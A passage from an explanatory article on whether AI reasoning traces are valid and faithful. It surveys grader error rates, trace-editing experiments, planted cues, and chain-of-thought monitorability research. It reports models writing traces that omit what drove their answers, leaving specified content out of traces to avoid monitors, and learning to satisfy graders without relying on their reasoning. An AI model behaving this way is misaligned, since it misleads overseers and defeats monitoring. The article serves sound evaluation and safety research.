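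The formula can give an impossible result. If the grader flags only 5% of the new traces, for example, the first row's rates imply that −6% are invalid. This means that either the sample is unrepresentative by chance or the false-alarm rate is lower on these traces. But even a plausible result doesn't guarantee that the rates carry over. The best remedy is to have experts label a random sample of the new traces and to estimate the error rates from those.

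### Whether the score measures reasoning

A precise score can still measure the wrong thing. Measurement validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is said to measure. It is separate from the validity of the traces.

Researchers often cite a score's correlation with accuracy as evidence for the score, but they interpret it in opposite ways. Kim and Yang take their correlation of 0.74 as support for TRACE, while Şenol and colleagues take the lack of a significant correlation (−0.083) as a sign that their coherence measure adds something new. Neither result shows that a score measures validity, because accuracy would correlate perfectly with itself and a random number would not correlate with it at all.

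The coherence measure checks only for contradictions, so it should give the Cork trace full marks. Şenol and colleagues acknowledge that it detects only local contradictions and does not assess whether an argument is valid as a whole.

A more direct check is to apply the two tests for graders to the score itself. Breaking the argument should lower the score, and rewording the argument should not. TRACE fails both tests on the examples about Pip. Another check is to compare two measures of the same property. In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, the rubric scores and those of a process reward model had a correlation of only 0.15 over all traces, but 0.78 among the traces in which the models were most confident. Either at least one of the two is a poor general measure of reasoning quality, or they measure different qualities.

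Evaluators also have to check a grader's accuracy on each criterion separately because, as Lee and Hockenmaier warn in their survey, a grader that does well on one may do badly on another. The results for ReasonEval illustrate this. Xia and colleagues tested its largest version on solutions with correct answers. Given one flawed solution and one sound one, it would rank them correctly 90.8% of the time. For redundant and non-redundant solutions, the figure was 62.7%, when guessing would give 50%. The two test sets contained different solutions, and people also find redundancy harder to define, which may explain part of the gap.

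*The Refutability Gap* (Mossel et al.) demands that claims about model reasoning be refutable. "This model reasons well" fails that standard, and so does "this model has a reasoning score of 0.8" if nobody has said what would make the score wrong. An evaluator could claim that at most 5% of a model's correct answers to a certain set of problems have invalid traces. The evaluator would first fix the definition of a step, the grader and the rule for combining verdicts, then have experts check a random sample of the correct answers. If 60 of 500 sampled answers (12%) had invalid traces, the claim would be refuted.

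Researchers who chose a formula because it correlates with accuracy can still test it by keeping it unchanged and predicting its results on new models and problems. If they claim that the score measures validity, the problems should include invalid arguments with correct answers, because a score that only tracks accuracy would rate those arguments too highly.

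## Whether a valid trace shows how the model reached its answer

A high validity score describes a text. An evaluator who wants to conclude from it that the model reasoned well needs several premises:

1. The trace is valid.
2. The model itself wrote the text that the grader scored.
3. The model's answer depended on that text.
4. The steps helped the model in the way a reader would expect from their meaning.
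5. The trace leaves out nothing that decided the answer.
6. So the model reached its answer through the valid argument in the trace.

Tests of validity support only the first premise. Suppose the query about Pip also contains the remark "A professor thinks the answer is yes". A model could then reach the answer "yes" in any of these ways:

| | Faithful trace | Unfaithful trace |
|---|---|---|
| Valid trace | The model relies on Pip being a wren and writes "Pip is a wren, so Pip is a bird, so Pip has feathers" | The model copies the professor's answer and writes the same trace about wrens |
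| Invalid trace | The model relies on Cork and writes "Pip lives in Cork, so Pip has feathers" | The model copies the professor's answer and writes the same trace about Cork |

Even a perfect validity test can only tell the rows apart. Telling the columns apart takes experiments on the model.

### Editing the trace

One such experiment is to edit a trace and have the model answer from the edited version. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, illustrate this with the question of what 5! equals. The trace first writes out 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5, then gives the product as 120, then states the answer. Four common edits would work like this:

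| Edit | What the model sees | Result if the answer depends on the trace | Why the result can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Only the first line, then a request for the answer | The answer often changes | The model may finish the calculation without writing it down |
| Inserted error | The product is 100 | The answer becomes 100 | The model may notice the error and correct it |
| Deleted step | The line with the product is missing | The answer often changes | The gap may be easy to fill |
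| Paraphrase | The same steps in other words | The answer stays the same | A new style may affect the model even if the content is the same |

Lanham and colleagues concluded that traces can be faithful if the model size and task are right. So a result for one model on one task is weak evidence about other models or tasks.

Truncation also doesn't always stop the model's reasoning. Testers often cut a trace short by inserting the marker that normally ends the reasoning, but Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Spurious CoT Termination*, found that the model may go on reasoning in what should be its answer. A tester who looks only at the final result would then wrongly conclude that the model didn't need the missing steps.

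A trace as a whole can affect a model's answer even if many of its steps don't. According to Quanta Magazine, Weiyan Shi and colleagues found in 2025 that 30% to 60% of the steps in open reasoning models' traces had minimal causal effect on the answers to mathematics questions. Removing half the steps barely affected performance.

In *Decorative Chain-of-Thought*, Saffarini tested eleven Claude and GPT models on reasoning traces corrupted by wrong arithmetic, reversed logic, a changed fact or a missing step. Saffarini tried each type of corruption on 30 problems per model, for 1,320 trials in all. In each trial, the model gave one answer by following the corrupted reasoning and another by solving the problem from scratch. The first answer is a control that shows whether the model can follow the edited trace. Saffarini calls a trace decorative if the model can repeat the corrupted reasoning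 on demand but its own answer doesn't change.

The traces counted as faithful in 56.1% of trials. The newest large models scored 67–69% and the smallest 35–42%. Saffarini puts the share of decorative traces at roughly a fifth of trials, so the traces in the remaining quarter or so presumably failed in some other way.

*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) reports a more extreme result. In its tests of 14 models on four medical benchmarks, corrupting the trace did not change accuracy. But writing a trace had not improved the open models' accuracy over answering directly. The result is good evidence that these models didn't need a trace for these questions, but not that they would ignore one on questions where they needed it.

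### Recovery from an inserted error

If a model gives the same answer after an error is inserted into its trace, it may have ignored the trace, or it may have read the trace closely enough to find the error. The first explanation suggests that the trace is unfaithful, while the second is consistent with a faithful one.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, provide evidence of recovery. They edited the traces of nine open reasoning models at five points and had each model continue from the edit eight times. In one problem, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a number 12 less than nine times the original. The number is 64, since 564 = 9 × 64 − 12. One edit added the false claim that nine times any two-digit number is always 10 less than the number with a 5 in front.

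In most cases, the majority of the eight continuations still reached the right answer. Larger models recovered more often, and early edits did more harm than late ones. Every model had originally solved all the problems, so recovery may be less common on problems at the limit of a model's ability.

Irrelevant or misleading insertions made traces more than 200% longer in some settings, which suggests that the models were not ignoring the edits. Expressions such as "wait" and "let me check" often appeared when models recovered from an edit. Paraphrasing was meant to keep the content the same, but it removed many of these expressions and lowered accuracy. A changed answer after a paraphrase therefore doesn't prove that the original wording contained hidden information.

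Some of the supposed errors may not have been errors, so the model had nothing to recover from. Von Recum and colleagues give, as an example of an incorrect reasoning step, the statement that the new number is 500 plus the original and 12 less than nine times the original, but this correctly restates the problem.

Recovery from inserted errors can also distort comparisons between models. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) had 13 models complete edited partial solutions to grade-school math problems. In one problem, Mona plays in nine groups with four other people each, and the edited solution gives 9 × 4 as 15. Errors of this kind reduced small models' accuracy by 50–60%, while larger models were much less affected. An inserted-error test would rate the larger models as less faithful, though they may just be better at noticing the error.

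Saffarini tried to separate the two explanations by asking models whether a corrupted trace contained an error. The models detected only 4.1% of errors when given a hint and 1.5% without one. If these figures reflect what the models could notice, recovery can't explain many of the unchanged answers. But the rates are surprisingly low compared with those in other tests. GPT-5, one of Saffarini's models, detected about half of the planted flaws in the VAIR tests, and von Recum and colleagues report that o3 located the first mistake in 64% to 92% of traces, depending on the task. Detection in Saffarini's test also rose above 95% when the traces had a fixed "Step 1, Step 2" layout, which Saffarini attributes to simple text matching. Because detection depended so much on layout, the low rates are weak evidence that the models had overlooked the errors.

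Testers can reduce the ambiguity by reading what the model writes after the edit. If it writes "9 × 4 is 36, not 15", that is clear evidence of recovery, though a model could also correct the error without mentioning it. As a stronger control, testers can change something the model can't check, such as a tool measurement that appears only in the trace. If the answer stays the same, recovery is not a plausible explanation.

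### Traces that state the answer

Many traces end with a sentence such as "The answer is 24", so editing the end of the trace changes the stated answer as well as the reasoning. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) tested how much this matters.

Garcia gave Qwen 2.5-3B, a small open model, worked solutions to GSM8K problems. Corrupting the last third of each solution cut accuracy from 97% to 21%. When Garcia removed the sentence stating the answer, the same kind of corruption cut accuracy only from 96% to 92%, so most of the apparent importance of the last steps came from that one sentence.

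In a second experiment, Garcia varied the steps and the stated answer separately. The table shows how often two models gave the right answer.

| Steps | Stated answer | Qwen 2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong | Right | 95% | 98.7% |
| Right | Wrong | 40% | 35.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 4.7% |

The stated answer mattered much more than the steps, but the steps still had an effect. When the stated answer was wrong, correct steps raised Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy from 2% to 40%.

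Larger models were less likely to copy a wrong answer from the end of a correct solution. Qwen 2.5-7B did so every time, Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) 30% of the time, and Qwen 2.5-32B 1% of the time. The 7B model was given a more strongly worded wrong ending than the two larger ones, which may account for part of the difference. Garcia's results are therefore a reason for caution about tests on small models, and the problem may be minor for large ones.

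Even the sentence that replaces the stated answer can affect the result. When Garcia ended the solutions with "Let me verify this computation", Qwen 2.5-7B put a minus sign in front of 94 of 100 answers.

Garcia recommends three controls: measuring accuracy without any trace, recording where the trace states the answer, and corrupting every part of the trace in turn. The first control can reveal reliance on the trace that the corruption test alone would miss. Qwen 2.5-3B solved only 6% of the problems from the question alone, so it needed the solutions. Yet once the stated answer was removed, corrupting any one third of the solution lowered its accuracy by at most about six points, so the other two thirds were usually enough.

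These experiments mostly test how a model reads a finished solution that someone else wrote. Evidence on what happens while a model writes its own trace is mixed. Garcia found that models had settled on an answer early in fewer than 5% of cases. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained linear probes on models' internal activity just before the trace began, and on most tasks the probes predicted the final answer with an AUC above 0.9, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their steering experiments indicate that this activity also influences the answer. The difference may come from the tasks, since a model can more easily lean towards "yes" in advance than towards the result of a long calculation.

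### Influences that the trace leaves out

A trace can contribute to an answer and still omit the factor that determined it. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues tested this by planting cues in prompts, such as by making the same option correct in every worked example. Models changed their answers to fit the cue and wrote plausible reasoning that didn't mention it. Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* gave similar hints to models trained to reason at length, and these models often left the hints out of their traces too.

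Models that follow cues equally often can differ greatly in how often they mention them. *Towards Agentic Failure Analysis* reports that planted cues changed 1.3% of GPT-4o's correct answers to GSM8K problems, and 1.2% of Claude Sonnet 4's, to wrong ones. But GPT-4o mentioned the cue in 13% of its traces and Claude in 75%. If these rates cover all the trials, most of the mentions come from cases in which the cue didn't change the answer. A trace that mentions a cue only to reject it would also count, so the 75% doesn't measure how often Claude admitted that a cue influenced it.

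Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to treating every omission as unfaithful. They used three kinds of hint: a professor's opinion, the answer in the prompt's metadata, and black squares marking an option. When three small models switched to the hinted answer, at least 80% of their traces didn't mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava argue that a short text can't list everything that influenced an answer, so many of these traces may be incomplete rather than unfaithful.

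Their best evidence comes from mediation analysis, which separates two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. It can act directly, or it can change the trace, which then changes the answer. To separate them, Zaman and Srivastava combined questions and traces from runs with and without the hint. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Question | Trace | Probability of the hinted answer |
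|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | Written without the hint | 0.10 |
| With the hint | Written without the hint | 0.30 |
| Without the hint | Written with the hint | 0.45 |

The direct effect is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20, and the effect through the trace is 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35. With the professor hint, the effect through the trace was statistically distinguishable from zero for all three small models on every task, even though the traces didn't mention the professor. With the metadata hint, the direct effect was usually larger.

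This supports their claim that a trace can affect the model's answer without mentioning a cue. It is less clear how much of that effect comes from the reasoning in the trace. At least some of the traces state an answer, and a trace written with the hint will tend to state the hinted answer. Garcia's experiments show that small models often copy a stated answer regardless of the steps in the trace.

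Another of their arguments is weaker. They sampled many traces for each question and calculated the probability that at least one of *k* traces would mention the hint. For Gemma-3-4B with the professor hint, this was close to 0.9 with 16 traces. A 13% chance of mentioning the hint in each independent trace would be enough to produce that result, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is about 0.89. At that rate, someone who reads a single trace, as users normally do, would see no mention of the hint 87% of the time.

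Zaman and Srivastava reply that the probability hardly rose for the other two hints, which they take as evidence against occasional, random mentions. But the probability would also hardly rise if the model had a very low chance of mentioning those hints. The model they used to detect mentions was also unreliable, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%, though other parts of their results held when they kept only traces that contained none of the hint's words.

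Zaman and Srivastava's title answers *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a position paper that first appeared in 2025. It argues that a trace is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretation of a model. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues still want to use traces for communication and monitoring, and Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all traces are faithful. The practical problem for someone scoring validity remains either way. If the professor's opinion led the model to construct a valid argument for "yes", the trace contributed to the answer, but the model might have constructed an equally fluent argument for "no" if the professor had said "no".

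### Whether the content of the steps matters

An answer can depend on a trace without depending on the argument a reader finds in it. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports that reducing traces for calculation problems to their numbers and symbols had little effect on accuracy, so the intermediate results mattered more than the sentences around them. *State over Tokens* (2025) proposes more generally that a trace stores the state of a computation between one token and the next, and that its role for the model may differ from its meaning in English. If so, the model could need the connecting claims that a validity grader examines less than any other part of the trace.

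In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested how much a trace's content matters by training small models from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each training trace recorded the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising cell next. A program could replay a model's trace and reject it if, for example, it passed through a wall or led to a different path from the one in the answer.

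They then trained models with the traces swapped between mazes, so that each trace described the wrong maze. On mazes without loops, the model trained on correct traces found a path in 79.9% of cases, the one trained on swapped traces in 83.3%, and one trained without traces in 10.0%. The model trained on swapped traces produced no valid traces. On some unfamiliar mazes, models trained on swapped traces did much better than those trained on correct ones. In the iGSM experiments, however, swapped traces worked no better than no traces.

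Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that traces help because of their consistent form rather than correct content. Their results show that a model can benefit from a trace with no relevant content. But models trained on correct traces may still have used the content of theirs, because different training can lead to different ways of solving the same problem. Editing those models' traces would test this more directly.

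The study also examined reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce outputs that earn a reward, here given for correct solutions. The table shows results for the two normal models on the kind of maze each had trained on.

| Training mazes | Correct paths, before → after | Share of correct paths with a valid trace, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Without loops | 79.9% → 89.6% | 97.1% → 98.2% |
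| Randomly placed walls | 56.2% → 89.1% | 81.1% → 43.4% |

Validity rose a little for the first model, so the paper's summary is slightly too strong in saying that it didn't improve. For the second model, the share of all mazes with both a correct path and a valid trace fell from 45.6% (0.562 × 0.811) to 38.7% (0.891 × 0.434), so new correct answers with invalid traces don't fully explain the decline in validity. Rewarding correct answers can therefore make a model less likely to produce valid traces, even when most of its traces were valid at first. These were small models trained on one task, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other models or tasks.

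### Summaries and unwritten reasoning

When companies keep raw traces private, outsiders can't score them. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares companies' documentation as of May 2026, reports that OpenAI provides summaries and a count of hidden tokens. It lists Anthropic's traces as full, summarised or omitted, with omission the default for some of the newest models. Quanta Magazine, however, describes the raw traces as private.

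A summary of a reasoning trace can be more valid than the trace itself. Suppose a model writes "Pip lives in Cork, so Pip has feathers", then adds that Pip is a wren. A summariser might leave out Cork and add the missing step, that wrens are birds and birds have feathers. A grader would give the summary full marks, partly for reasoning the summariser added. A summary can also omit a necessary step and score lower than the trace would. A score for a summary should be labelled as such.

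Models are also getting better at solving problems with no visible reasoning. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models were limited to problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their traces when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes this as part of a wider weakening of the properties that let people monitor AI systems.

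OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the ability to reason without a trace to better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Some changes in model design also increase it. OpenAI therefore expects the problem to grow as models become more capable.

If a model can solve hard problems without written reasoning, a problem's difficulty is weaker evidence that the model needed its trace. The model may still use the trace when it writes one. Evaluators can check whether it needs the trace by measuring its accuracy on the same problems with written reasoning turned off, where the developer allows this.

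### Training on the score

If developers reward a model for high validity scores, the model may learn to reason better or to write traces that the grader accepts. Suppose 30% of a model's traces are invalid, and a grader flags 80% of the invalid traces and 10% of the valid ones. Of every 100 traces, 6 invalid and 63 valid ones pass. If the developer then trains the model to write only the kinds of trace that passed, in the same proportions, 8.7% will still be invalid.

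The traces have improved, but the remaining invalid ones are the kinds the grader misses, so it now flags almost none. Its detection rate has fallen from 80% to about zero, and correcting the score with the old rate would give the wrong result. The developer needs a different grader, or experts, to find out how many invalid traces remain.

Rewarding validity can also make traces less faithful. If a model relies on an irrelevant fact and says so, its trace is invalid but shows what went wrong. If training teaches the model to write a valid argument while still relying on that fact, its validity score rises and the trace no longer shows the fault.

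Rewarding faithfulness directly is difficult too. In *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) penalised unfaithful reasoning and found that models could comply on the surface without relying on their traces. They transferred internal activity between runs to estimate how much the trace's content influenced the answer, and often found little or no influence, even when the trace was long and detailed. The models learned to produce what the measure could detect, as with TRACE, which rewarded the form of an argument.

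Keeping the score out of training doesn't remove every such pressure. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several others that researchers have identified, including accidentally showing the trace to the grader that determines the reward. Even rewarding only the final output may affect the trace, because the same model writes both.

Some training may help, however. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded models for traces that were informative about the models' outputs. The method uses no labels or monitor, so the model has no grader to fool. They tested it on three models whose traces had become harder to monitor, for example because earlier training had compressed them. Monitoring improved in all three. Traces and outputs also became more consistent with each other.

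That helps link the trace to the answer, but an invalid step like the one about Cork can also be informative. Evaluators would still have to test the steps separately and edit the trace to check whether the model uses them.
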